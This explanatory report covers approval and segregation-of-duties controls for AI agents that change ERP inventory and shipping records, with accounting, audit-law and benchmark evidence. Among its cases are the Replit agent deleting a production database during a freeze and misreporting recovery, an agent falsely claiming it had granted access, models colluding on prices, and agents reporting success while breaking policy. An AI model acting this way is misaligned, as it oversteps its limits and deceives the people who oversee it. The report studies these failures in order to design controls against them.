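# Approval and segregation-of-duties controls for AI agents that change inventory and shipping records

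## What an agent changes when it writes to inventory and shipping systems

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out steps in other software with limited human supervision. Companies that store and ship goods are beginning to let agents change live records, such as how many units are on a shelf, which order they are assigned to and where a truck goes. Approval controls determine which changes take effect immediately and which need someone's consent first. Segregation of duties, long used in financial control, divides a transaction among parties so that no one party can start, approve, carry out and conceal it. As of December 2026, companies can find guidance on applying both controls to agents, but there is no established standard.

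A write action, or change, is any step that alters a record in another system, such as lowering a stock level. Looking up the stock level is a read. The writes discussed here are made to production systems, which are the live systems a business runs on, not test copies.

### The software, and what acts in it

Four kinds of software hold inventory and shipping records. An enterprise resource planning (ERP) system keeps a company's stock, orders and accounts in linked records. A warehouse management system directs the physical work inside a building, including which bin a worker should go to. An order management system takes customers' orders and decides which site fills them, and a transport management system books carriers and plans routes. Some companies buy all four as one suite and others connect separate products, but in both cases the records depend on each other, so a change to one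 tends to affect others.

*AI Agent*, by the software vendor Oracle, describes the Fulfillment Processing Assistant, an agent the company built for rush orders. When a customer service representative asks the shipping manager to expedite an order, the manager would normally have to search for it across several pages and wait for each step to finish. With the agent, the manager types a request such as "Ship confirm shipment 2457629" and the agent carries it out. In the 26A edition of *AI Agent*, the agent can also pick an order that has no detailed reservation. It suggests a storage area based on default settings or availability, and the user confirms or replaces the suggestion.

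Microsoft's connector for its Dynamics 365 ERP system gives agents much broader access. It lets them create, read, update and delete records, and perform "nearly any function that's available to a user". The software rejects calls to anything outside the security role that a company gives the agent.

It is hard to tell how many companies use agents this way, because most accounts come from sellers. In January 2026, Manhattan Associates, which makes warehouse software, named the power-management company Eaton as an early customer, but the benefit it described was deploying workers more nimbly, not adjusting stock. The consultancy Deloitte lists rerouting shipments and reallocating inventory among the things agents do automatically, but this describes what the technology offers, not how many companies use it.

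Older programs use the same records but pose different problems. A fixed-rule bot follows instructions a programmer wrote in advance (if the parcel weighs under 20 kilograms, assign carrier A), so a tester can check the rule once and expect the same result every time. A forecasting program estimates next month's demand and gives the figure to a planner. An agent works out its own steps from a request and the state of the records, and may take different steps the next time. Oracle's *Supply Chain & Manufacturing features with AI* makes a similar distinction, labelling some features "Predictive" and others "Agent". SupplyChain360's *Manhattan Associates Deploys AI Agents at Scale*, a trade report on a vendor's keynote, contrasts agents, which it says adapt to order spikes, with "static rule-based automation".

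The labels are a poor guide to risk, though, because the controls a system needs depend on whether it writes to records. A forecast connected to automatic reordering changes records without any language model. Some products sold as agents only advise, such as the Wave Coordinator in Manhattan Associates' *Why Manhattan Active® Agents Are the Right AI for Supply Chain Commerce*, which recommends other stock when a batch of orders runs short. The inventory-aging agent in Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Oracle AI Agents to Drive Greater Efficiency* recommends returns and transfers and also carries out the ones selected.

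### One order, from the receiving dock to the invoice

Suppose a distributor buys a part at $45 each, and a clerk posts a goods receipt for 200 of them. In SAP's ERP software, that posting increases the valued stock by the delivered quantity and creates an accounting document. An agent with access at this point could change the quantity received, the lot number or the storage location. If the truck held only 180 parts, the record would overstate the distributor's stock by 20 parts, or $900 at the purchase price.

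While the parts are on the shelf, an agent could change their recorded quantity, location, or status (available, damaged or on hold). Staff check these records with cycle counts, in which they regularly count part of the stock by hand and compare the result with the system's record. If the two differ, someone has to post the difference, and SAP notes that adjusting the quantity also changes the value of the stock.

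A customer now orders all 200. The order record holds the item, quantity, price, promised date and delivery address, and a reservation ties the parts to the order. An agent could edit any of these, and the edits affect later steps. According to Oracle, when an order line is split in two, the shipping software also splits the matching delivery line, the stock reservation and the warehouse's instruction to move the goods. If the line has already gone to the warehouse, the software sends it back a stage and cancels that instruction, so a small edit to the order can stop work in the warehouse.

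The next step is pick release, the signal to fetch the goods, followed by picking, packing and staging. During these steps, an agent could change which orders go first, which shelf and lot the parts come from, and what container they travel in. When Oracle's agent stages an order by the quick route, the software selects lot and serial numbers automatically.

Then a person or an agent confirms that the goods have left, which Oracle calls ship confirm and SAP calls posting goods issue. Oracle's *Ship Confirm* describes an option that marks every line with no shipped quantity as fully shipped. This saves typing, but it also means the record can show goods as shipped before they leave. No other record in the sequence has such wide consequences. According to SAP, a single goods issue creates a material document that serves as proof of the movement, creates an accounting document, lowers stock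 for both the site and the storage location, and updates the reservation. It also adds to the consumption figures that the planning software uses for forecasts, and it can start work in SAP's warehouse system if that system is connected.

Confirming a shipment also makes it ready to invoice. In SAP's *Executing the Shipping Process*, the delivery joins a list of items due for billing. In Oracle's support note *After Ship Confirmation*, the shipment closes and the order line moves to "Awaiting Billing". A chart on the US Department of Justice's *Process Flow For Intercompany Invoicing* page shows two branches from ship confirm, one to the inventory update and the other to the customer's invoice. A person may still prepare the invoice, but software can also generate it. The order software in IBM's *Create shipment invoice* can generate invoices from either orders or shipments, and IBM warns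 customers to configure only one of those for a given order line, presumably because using both would bill the customer twice.

Shipping records include the carrier, service level, route and destination, and the last record is the delivery confirmation. An agent that can redirect a shipment may change the first four after the goods have left the building.

### Transactions, master data and configuration

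Most of the changes in that walk-through are transactions, each of which records or orders one event, such as a receipt, a transfer or a shipment. Transactions draw on master data, which are standing facts such as reorder points (the stock levels at which the software buys more), supplier lead times, unit costs and customers' default addresses. If an agent enters a wrong address on one order, it misdirects one shipment, but a wrong default address misdirects every later order until somebody notices.

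An agent's configuration covers its instructions, the documents it consults, the tools it can call, and its permissions and limits. Editing the configuration doesn't move stock, but it can affect every decision the agent makes afterwards. For example, Oracle's agent bases its packing advice on a policy document that an administrator uploads and publishes, so replacing that document can change the advice for many later orders.

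Vendors already treat configuration separately, because an agent that could raise its own limits would not be constrained by them. Oracle assigns different roles to people who manage agents and people who use them. Microsoft blocks its connector from several administrative forms, including those for assigning user roles and configuring the separation of duties.

### Effects on the accounts

If the distributor's agent writes off all 200 parts after a cycle count, and each is carried at $45, inventory on the balance sheet falls by $9,000 and the matching expense lowers pre-tax profit by the same amount. This corrects the accounts if the parts are gone, but if the agent misread the count and they are in the next aisle, the company understates its inventory and its profit.

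Confirming a shipment too early can change four account balances, more than a write-off does. According to SAP's *Understanding the Sell from Stock Process*, the software records the cost of goods sold at goods issue, which for this order again takes $9,000 out of inventory. The billing document that follows triggers entries to revenue and to receivables, the money customers owe.

Revenue that the software has posted is not necessarily correct. *IFRS 15 In Practice*, from the accounting network BDO, explains that under the international standard a seller recognises revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer. US rules share that principle. The terms of sale usually determine when control passes. If it passes at the seller's dock, a truthful shipment confirmation on 31 December supports revenue in December. If it passes on arrival and the truck arrives on 3 January, the revenue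 belongs to the new year, even if the seller sent the invoice before year-end. If the parts never left the shelf, the confirmation ordinarily supports no revenue. An agent clearing a backlog on the last evening of the year could make many such errors in entries that look routine.

### Effects on the goods

An accountant can reverse an entry the same afternoon, but a shipping mistake takes longer to undo. If a pallet has gone to the wrong city, correcting the address in the database does not move it. The distributor has to pay for freight a second time to bring it back or send it on, and the customer who needed it is still without it.

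Quantity errors are harder to notice. If the record shows more stock than the shelf holds, the software commits parts that aren't there and delays reordering. If it shows less, the company buys parts it already has.

A wrong reorder point can take weeks to show. Say the distributor sells 40 of a part each day and the supplier takes 10 days to deliver. It needs 400 units to cover the wait and keeps 100 more for safety, so it sets the reorder point at 500. An agent enters 50 instead. The software now places its order when 50 units remain, enough for 1.25 days of sales, and the part is out of stock for nearly nine days. The change itself had no dollar value. A wrong goods issue can also lead to wrong purchases later, because SAP's planning software bases its forecasts on the consumption recorded in goods issues.

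### Internal control, materiality and section 404

Internal control is the set of processes a company uses to keep its operations, records and legal obligations in order. Internal control over financial reporting is the part that makes its published accounts reliable. *AS 2201*, a standard from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), defines it as a process designed to give "reasonable assurance". Much of the definition applies to warehouses. It covers records that accurately reflect what happens to a company's assets, spending that management has authorised, and the prevention or timely detection of unauthorised use or disposal of assets where the effect on the accounts could be material.

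Preventive controls, such as holding a large write-off until a supervisor approves it, aim to stop errors or fraud before they happen. Detective controls, such as cycle counts, aim to find them afterwards. The PCAOB says that effective control often combines the two. *Segregation of duties and access security*, guidance from the accounting-software vendor Sage Intacct, argues that many organisations rely too heavily on access limits when reports and monitoring often work well in small and medium-sized firms. That advice is sensible for the ledger but less reassuring for shipments, because a report on Friday about goods that left on Monday may come too late to get them back.

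A misstatement in the accounts is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. There is no fixed dollar threshold, so a $9,000 error would be trivial for a large distributor but might not be for a very small one. Small errors are also considered together, since the PCAOB's definition of a significant account includes misstatements "when aggregated with others".

A material weakness is the most severe grade of control failure. It exists when there is a reasonable possibility that a company's controls will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time, even if no misstatement has occurred. The PCAOB tells auditors to test a control directly rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors. A company that gave an agent broad write access and then found nothing wrong in its accounts would still have to show that its controls operated.

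For companies listed in the United States, much of this is a legal duty under Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Management assessment of internal controls*. Section 404(a) requires a company's annual report to state that management is responsible for internal control over financial reporting and to give management's assessment of whether it is effective. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to attest to that assessment. Section 404 applies to companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, except registered investment companies. It does not apply to a private distributor that files no such reports, whatever its lenders may ask for.

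Fewer companies need the auditor's attestation. Emerging growth companies, a category for newer issuers, are exempt, as are the smaller companies that the SEC classes as non-accelerated filers. An SEC rule that took effect in April 2020 also exempted certain low-revenue companies, though their management must still assess the controls.

The group of companies subject to attestation may shrink again. In *Enhancing the Public Company Reporting Framework* (2026), the SEC proposed on 19 May to limit attestation to large accelerated filers and to raise the threshold for that class from $700 million to $2 billion of public float, the market value of shares held by outside investors. By the SEC's figures, 19.2% of public companies would be in the class, down from 35.4% now. Attestation is currently also required for accelerated filers, a class the proposal would abolish. All public companies would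 still need management's own assessment, according to the accounting firm Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman still described the change as a proposal on 23 November and expected final rules on significant SEC projects in early 2027.

### The distributor's figures

The distributor is hypothetical, and its numbers illustrate the arithmetic of control rather than estimate any real product's performance. Its agent proposes 1,000 changes a day to stock and shipping records, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. The company's approval threshold is $1,000, so a separate party must approve the 80 changes a day that exceed that amount.

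At $45 a part, the agent can write off 22 units ($990) without reaching the limit, but 23 units ($1,035) exceed it. The $9,000 write-off is nine times the limit. No dollar limit would catch the mistyped reorder point, because it has no price attached. The totals are not enough to determine how many of the 20 wrong changes are among the 80 large ones. If large and small changes are equally likely to be wrong, between one and two of the wrong changes a day are large, and the remaining 18 or so are below the threshold.

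## How agents have performed when allowed to make changes

The distributor's error rate of 20 wrong changes in every 1,000 is an assumption, and measured rates are hard to find. Researchers have mostly measured whether an agent completes a whole task correctly or how much money it makes. Companies can't use either measure to work out what share of individual changes will be wrong, but both show how agents go wrong and how predictable they are.

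Different causes of wrong changes need different controls. Suppose the distributor's agent has to move 200 parts to another bin. It may make an honest error, such as entering the wrong bin number. It may misread policy by misapplying or forgetting the company's rule that damaged parts go into quarantine. It may be manipulated through text it reads, such as an instruction in a supplier's delivery note to mark the parts as scrapped. Or it may act beyond the task by moving the parts correctly and then canceling another customer's order to free up space.

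### Agents running a shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early trial with real stock, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, conducted the trial with Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety. The agent lost money, and employees talked it into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, far below cost.

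The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and it was instructed to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the required research among its most effective changes. The agent still had no access to payments, so it had to go to a person before buying anything.

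The agent remained easy to manipulate. During a vote on a name for a new "CEO" agent, an employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in their part of the company had backed one suggestion. The agent accepted this and ended up announcing that a staff member called Mihir was the actual chief executive. The people running the trial had to reverse the decision. The warehouse equivalent would be an email claiming that the shipping manager has already agreed to a new delivery address.

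The agent also made mistakes when nobody was trying to trick it. When someone reported shoplifting, the agent offered that person a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, although it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. It was also ready to agree to a fixed price in advance for a large quantity of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The job offer went beyond the agent's task, while the onion contract is closer to a misread policy, although nobody had given the agent the rule.

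The "CEO" agent was the part of the trial most like an approval control, because the shopkeeping agent needed its permission for financial decisions. After its introduction, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than 100, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all the revenue. Anthropic thinks the two agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same underlying model. Several things changed at once, so the trial can't isolate the CEO agent's effect, but it gives reason to doubt that a different job title is enough to make one agent an effective check on another.

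Project Vend offers limited evidence of how an agent would perform in a warehouse. The stock fitted in a few fridges and vending machines, and many of the customers were colleagues trying to trick the agent for fun. A warehouse agent would probably face fewer pranks, but the people who did try to deceive it would have more to gain.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent manages a vending business. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent handles stock, orders and prices for a simulated year, and has to deal with adversarial suppliers and failed deliveries. The agent's score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs.

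Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a competitive version of the simulation in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models had begun coordinating prices by email once they learned they were competing. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. In the United States, competitors who agree on minimum prices would ordinarily be breaking the law. The bank balance used as the score measures neither the legality of an agent's conduct nor the accuracy of its stock records, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with those records.

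### Ordering stock in a simulated supply chain

Researchers have studied reordering under more controlled conditions, using a classroom exercise called the Beer Game. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory decide how much to order from the next business up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, only the retailer sees customer demand, and the players pay for both excess stock and unfilled orders. Human players tend to overreact to shortages, and the swings in orders grow further up the chain.

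In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put language models in all four roles and ran the 25-week game 30 times for each model. They compared the costs with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students who had played under the same conditions. On average, agents using GPT-5 mini had costs 33% lower than the student teams, and agents using Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77% lower.

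Some runs were much worse than the average. GPT-5 mini's mean cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644 with the same instructions and set-up. In a closer study of Qwen-3 4B that also held customer demand fixed, small differences in early orders grew over the weeks and from one business to the next.

Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not make the results more consistent. This suggests that the model lacked a sound ordering policy and that the variation was more than random noise. A hard budget, enforced by software that blocked any order larger than the agent's available funds, worked better. It cut average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The limit stopped panic buying but did not improve any model's reasoning about stock.

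The game has one product and no lot numbers, addresses or damaged goods, and the models tested are small by current standards, so the cost savings are weak evidence of what the distributor would save. The warning about averages is more useful. If the distributor tried an agent for six months and liked the result, it would have seen the equivalent of about one run of the game, and GPT-5 mini's typical run looked fine too.

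### Benchmarks with written rules

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with known correct outcomes. The most relevant ones here give an agent a company's records and rules, let it make changes, then inspect the database.

The newest scores are from October 2026. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 tasks in areas such as retail, payments and customer support. All three researchers work at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software and agents to go with it. A task counted as complete only if the agent met every requirement. On a single run, the best system (Gemini 3.8 Flash) completed 83.60% of tasks, and the two weakest each completed 64.32%.

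Gemini's success rate averaged 85.53% over three runs, and it completed 78.20% of the tasks all three times. An agent with an 85.53% chance of success on every task would complete only about 63% of them all three times. Gemini's failures must therefore cluster on particular tasks, and a company could find some of those by first testing the agent on a copy of its own system.

About 165 of the tasks explicitly prohibited certain actions, such as altering a particular record. Across all 16 systems, agents respected the prohibitions in 91.2% of trials, and the remaining 8.8% includes attempts that the software blocked. But they completed the full task in only 66.8% of trials, so most failures on these tasks came from doing permitted work badly. In one trial, an agent processed a $15.50 sale twice. Its reply to the customer and the order of its steps were correct, and the only sign of the error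 was a loyalty balance of 310 instead of 155. An agent that posted the same goods issue twice could similarly leave a wrong stock figure as the only sign of its error.

Software may repeat a task daily, so three runs are not many. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study with several authors at Microsoft, tested each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and internal support. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.50% of attempts. It passed 241 tasks (about 48%) on all 20 attempts and failed 106 tasks every time.

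Two models in this study had similar average pass rates but would be very different to supervise. GPT-6 Astra passed 58.31% of attempts and Kimi K3 passed 57.37%, but Astra passed all 20 attempts on 231 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on only 68. A short pilot would expose many of the tasks that Astra can't do, but Kimi K3 could pass every task in the same pilot and then fail one of them the following week.

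Failed attempts also tended to look like finished work. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failures by 12 models, some of them weak, and found that 80.88% ended normally after the agent had made at least one call meant to change a record. In 43.30% of the failures, the agent made a change that the task did not call for. Some of these changes may be cases of an agent taking on more than it was asked to do, but others could be mistakes, such as updating the wrong customer's record.

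In one case, an employee wanted more access to an internal system. The agent requested the upgrade and received an error from the software, but told him it had updated his access. A company that relies on an agent's closing message would miss cases like this, which is one reason it matters what a human reviewer checks.

### Tests inside an ERP system

Most of these tasks resemble customer service more than warehouse work. The same is true of τ-bench, an older and widely used benchmark. Its retail database contains inventory, but the tasks involve work like returns, exchanges and account changes, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026).

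*Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) is closer to the distributor's situation. Its ERP-Bench has 300 tasks in order fulfilment, inventory and manufacturing, all inside Odoo, an ERP system that companies use. Ten practitioners with at least five years of ERP experience helped design the work. An agent might have to fill several orders on time from limited stock, while following the rules for choosing suppliers and keeping each purchase linked to its order.

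Agents followed all the rules and instructions in 25.9% of trials and found the best available solution in 17.4%. Both figures average over every model and every way of operating the software, including open-weight models that scored zero when they had to work from screenshots. Successors to the strongest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have since come out. The results are still poor, and this benchmark's tasks look most like the distributor's.

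A task of medium difficulty had about 73 separate checks, and failing any one of them failed the trial, so these results don't mean that three-quarters of the agents' changes were wrong. If an agent met each check 98% of the time, and the checks were independent, it would meet all 73 in only 23% of trials. Real checks are not independent, so this calculation can't be used to work out an error rate, but it does show that the distributor's 2% is compatible with an agent that fails most long tasks.

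Benchmarks can also contain errors. Rana and Ivanov cite earlier work in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks. They ran the same test on ERP-Bench, and the do-nothing agent failed all 300 tasks.

*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026), an earlier case study from the same group, tested agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios in Odoo. The Claude agent reliably scored above 80% on ten easy ones, such as creating a sales order or choosing the cheapest vendor. Performance broke down once a scenario involved five or more decisions and as many constraints.

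One task was to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. The agent decided that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched for a "fridge" location that did not exist, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away. The boards were in the warehouse with the rest of the stock. In a real company, this honest error would leave damaged boards on the books as good ones.

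Another task allowed purchases only from American vendors. The agent understood the rule but applied it by looking for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendors' names, even though the system held their addresses. In harder purchasing tasks, the agent looked up the rules on margins and lead times and then ignored them. Odoo rejected badly formed entries but accepted ones that broke company policy, so the agent received no signal that anything was wrong, and it almost always reported success. The distributor's own ERP system would probably behave the same way unless somebody had built the policy into it.

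The software around a model can greatly change these results. *STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study at the bank BMO, compared agents that used the same model with and without a structured workflow that controlled the order of steps and tracked progress. The tests included retail tasks and two of the bank's own processes. The workflow improved results in all 18 comparisons, and the share of tasks completed three times out of three rose by between 7.5 and 66.0 percentage points. BMO was testing its own design, so readers should treat the size of the gain with some caution. Still, a benchmark score describes a model together with its tools and workflow, so a company that changes any of these should test again.

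### When an agent changes live business data

The best-known incident happened in software development. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He reported that the agent deleted his production database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. It then told him, incorrectly, that he could not restore the data.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent, which still had the access it needed to delete the database. The agent had no separate test database to work in, and its destructive commands did not require individual approval before they ran. Replit said afterwards that it would separate test and production databases automatically.

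This action went against the task as well as beyond it. The data belonged to a new application, so the incident is weak evidence of how often an agent would damage an established company's records. But any company could have the same weakness. If the distributor tells its agent not to touch stock during the year-end count but leaves its write access in place, it is relying on the agent to comply. A warehouse might also take longer to notice the damage than Lemkin, who could see that his database was gone, because a quantity changed from 200 to 180 looks like any other quantity.

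Neither the Replit deletion nor any of the trials described here involved a material misstatement of stock in a company's accounts. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company that corrects an error before publishing its accounts will often have no reason to announce it, and readers of published accounts can't tell from an inventory write-down whether a person or an agent posted the entry that caused it.

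### How accurate are the records that people keep?

An agent can make some mistakes and still improve on current practice, because inventory records are often wrong. *Inventory Record Inaccuracy* (DeHoratius and Raman, 2008) reports that in 65% of nearly 370,000 records from 37 stores of one large retailer, the quantity in the system did not match the quantity in the store.

The retailer's 65% and the distributor's 2% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that the agent is far better. The 65% is the share of records that were wrong on the day of a count, after errors had built up from every cause, including theft and misplaced goods, while the 2% is the share of new changes that are wrong. Suppose each of the distributor's stock records changes once a week, and 2% of the changes are wrong. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, about 65% of the records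 will have received at least one wrong change after 52 weeks. A low error rate per change can therefore produce records as poor as the retailer's if nobody counts the stock.

The retailer's figure may also overstate the errors to expect in a warehouse. Customers in a store put goods back in the wrong place, which they can't do in a warehouse closed to them. A discrepancy of one unit also counted as an error, so many of the errors in the 65% may have been too small to matter to the accounts.

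The more practical problem for the distributor is that its agent will inherit any errors already in the inventory records, so it can follow its instructions correctly and still leave an order short. Unless the company counts a sample of its stock before giving the agent write access, it will have no good way to tell later which discrepancies the agent caused.

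## Segregation of duties and how it extends to agents

Companies have to let people change valuable records, even though people make mistakes and a few are dishonest. Segregation of duties limits the harm by involving a second party in each transaction. This works fairly well with people because two employees seldom make the same mistake at the same time and usually have little reason to cover for each other. A company can't assume the same about two agents, and especially not about two steps performed by one agent.

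### The four duties

Most versions of the convention separate four duties. Authorisation is deciding that something may happen, custody is controlling the goods or money, recording is entering the event in the books, and reconciliation is comparing the books with what is actually there. The *Segregation of Duties Handbook* gives an example from a local government's banking. An employee called Robert handles the cash but can't adjust accounting records or move funds between accounts. His three colleagues divide the other duties, and none of them has access to customers' payments.

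In the distributor's warehouse, each split prevents a different problem. If the worker who takes parts off the shelf can also edit the stock record, he can steal 10 parts and lower the record by 10, and the next cycle count will match the record. Separating custody from recording leaves a mismatch that a count can reveal. Separating custody from authorisation stops the worker from deciding alone that parts should leave the building. Separating authorisation from recording stops a clerk who mistyped a receipt from hiding the mistake with a write-off. Reconciliation belongs with someone who did none of the other work, because people tend to miss their own errors and won't report their own thefts.

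The number of functions isn't always four. Columbia University's *Learn about Internal Controls Best Practices* lists six steps that no one person should perform together, from initiating a transaction to reviewing the reports, and it treats accounting and reconciliation as a single function. Where a department can't divide the work, Columbia calls for a detailed review by a supervisor, a second-best check that auditors call a compensating control.

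Much business software reduces the convention to two parties. The maker proposes a change and the checker, a separate party, approves it.

### Conflicts in inventory and shipping

The table below applies the four duties to records an agent might change. It is an illustration, not a published standard, and a company's actual list would depend on its systems and what it sells.

| If one party can | and can also | this could happen |
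|---|---|---|
| count stock | post the adjustment | A theft or a miscount disappears from the records |
| post a goods receipt | approve the supplier's invoice | The company pays for 200 parts when 180 arrived |
| change a delivery address | release the shipment | Goods leave for an address that nobody else has seen |
| mark stock as scrap | dispose of it | Good stock leaves the building as waste |
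| record a customer's return | issue the credit | The customer gets a refund and keeps the goods |
| confirm a shipment | reconcile shipments with the carrier's records | A false or early confirmation goes unnoticed at year-end |
| change a reorder point | approve the purchase that follows | A typing error justifies its own purchase order |
| set an agent's limits | approve the changes it makes | The agent makes large changes that should have gone to a checker |

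Custody applies to agents even though they can't physically handle goods. Warehouse workers pick and load according to the instructions in the system, so an agent that can release a shipment controls the goods in practice.

An agent's inability to count physical stock matters more for reconciliation. The agent can compare two records, but they will match if both come from the same wrong entry. A person who goes to the shelf and counts 180 parts gives the company evidence that did not come from its own software.

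### Clark and Wilson's integrity model

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned this bookkeeping practice into a model of computer security. Military security policy was mainly about secrecy, but they argued that a business usually cares more about whether its data is correct. *Commercial Security*, a summary of their argument, gives the example of a stock list, which a company can check by counting the stock. Their paper prompted a specialist workshop that October, and NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records the result. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

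Under the model, users can change important records only through approved programs, which Clark and Wilson call transformation procedures. Each program must take the records from one valid state to another. For example, posting a goods issue for 200 parts must both lower the stock and update the order, or do neither. A separate set of programs, the integrity verification procedures, tests whether the records are valid at a given moment, much as a cycle count does in a warehouse.

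The system also keeps a list of which users may run which programs on which records, so a shipping clerk could run the goods-issue program on outbound orders but not on the scrap account. Somebody must certify that the whole list separates duties, and a person who certifies a program may not run it. Data from outside, such as a typed form, is untrusted, and a program must either convert it into valid data or reject it.

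All of this relies on the programs being correct, and businesses keep changing their programs. Some sensible systems also failed to satisfy Clark and Wilson's rules. The security consultants Nash and Poland described a widely used product for protecting financial transactions that included separation of duty but did not meet the rules.

### Static and dynamic separation

Most companies now enforce segregation of duties through role-based access control (RBAC), in which administrators attach permissions to roles and assign people to those roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues (2001) defined two ways of separating duties within RBAC in their proposal for a US standard. NIST describes the resulting standard, American National Standard 359-2004, as the industry's fundamental consensus on RBAC.

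Static separation limits which roles a person can hold at all. An administrator chooses a set of roles and a number n, and nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. Suppose the distributor's set is "edit addresses", "release shipments" and "post adjustments". If n is 2, each employee can hold only one of these roles, and if n is 3, an employee can hold any two.

Dynamic separation lets someone hold conflicting roles but not use them in the same session. It suits a small night shift, where the same supervisor may need to edit addresses on Monday and release shipments on Tuesday. But the supervisor could edit an address, log out, log in again and release the same order. To prevent this, the software has to track who has worked on each order across sessions. This matters more with an agent, which can end one session and start another in less than a second.

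In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty*, Kuhn (1997) treats a set of roles as safe if no user can complete a sensitive task alone. Formally, let C(t) be the set of permissions that a sensitive task t requires, and let P(u) be the set of permissions that user u has through all their roles combined. The roles are safe if C(t) is not a subset of P(u) for any user u or sensitive task t.

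Kuhn also showed how a scheme that looks safe can fail this test. Suppose the distributor makes the roles "order editor" and "shipment controller" mutually exclusive, and a shipment controller can choose carriers and release goods. Administrators later create a "carrier desk" role that can choose carriers and a "night desk" role that can release goods. An order editor who gets both new roles has every permission the exclusion was supposed to withhold. Kuhn further showed that once any two roles exclude each other, no role can contain all the others. A company that gives its agent an all-powerful administrator role has therefore given up separation for everything the agent does.

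### How companies applied the convention to bots

Companies had already extended segregation of duties to fixed-rule bots before agents arrived. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body that publishes a framework for internal control, issued guidance on these bots. Its later guidance, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), warns that generative AI can be confidently wrong.

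In Clark and Wilson's terms, a bot is a program, not a user. The people who wrote and approved its rule make the real decision. One employee can write the rule, another can test it, and a third can put it into the live system. The company then has to control who can change the rule and what else the bot's account can do.

SafePaaS's *Governing AI Agents and Non‑Human Identities in Oracle, SAP, and Business‑Critical SaaS* claims that companies frequently give bots' accounts too much access so that the bots don't fail mid-task, and seldom review that access as strictly as employees'. SafePaaS sells access-management software, so the claim needs independent support, but the temptation to grant too much access is real.

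An agent is harder to treat as a program because nobody can certify that it will leave the records valid every time. In tests by Li and colleagues, Kimi K3 often passed a task on one attempt and failed it on another. It makes more sense to treat an agent as a user with few permissions. The agent can then reach the records only through tested programs, and a checker reviews what those programs allow. In 2001, Ferraiolo and colleagues wrote that the concept of a user could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents", but they limited it to human beings for simplicity.

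### Where the separation collapses

Rules written for human users assume that two accounts belong to two different people. Suppose the distributor's agent misreads a count sheet, concludes that 200 parts are missing and proposes the $9,000 write-off. This is over the $1,000 limit, so the workflow passes it to an "inventory reviewer", which is the same agent with a different instruction. The reviewer approves it, and an "inventory poster", again the same agent, updates the record.

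The log for this write-off shows three job titles and three accounts, and no account holds conflicting roles, so the software finds no violation. But one system proposed, approved and carried out the change. If the reviewing agent reads the first step's explanation instead of the count sheet, it has almost no chance of noticing the misreading. For segregation of duties to work, the company has to treat agents that share a model, instructions and information as one party, even if they have separate accounts.

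A person can also end up both making and approving a change through an agent. For example, a sales representative might tell her agent to redirect an order. The agent files the request, and the system sends it to her for approval because she is authorised to approve agents' changes. The record shows the agent as requester and the representative as approver, but she is the maker because she started the change.

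Her approval has some value, since she may notice that the agent typed the wrong street. But it can't protect the company if she gave the agent the wrong address herself or wants the goods sent to a friend. The software should therefore trace each request to the person whose instruction started it and rule that person out as checker. When an agent runs on a schedule, no one's instruction starts the individual change, so the company could treat the agent's owner as the maker.

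Conflicts also arise across systems. In a 2026 analysis based on a SafePaaS post, NHI Mgmt Group, which offers training on managing machine accounts, describes a user who can create a supplier in SAP and approve the payment in Coupa, a purchasing system. Neither system contains both permissions, so a review of either one alone would miss the conflict. The distributor would have the same problem if its agent could edit addresses in the order management system and release goods in the warehouse management system. Kuhn's test still applies, but P(u) must include the agent's permissions in every connected product, and often no single administrator can list them.

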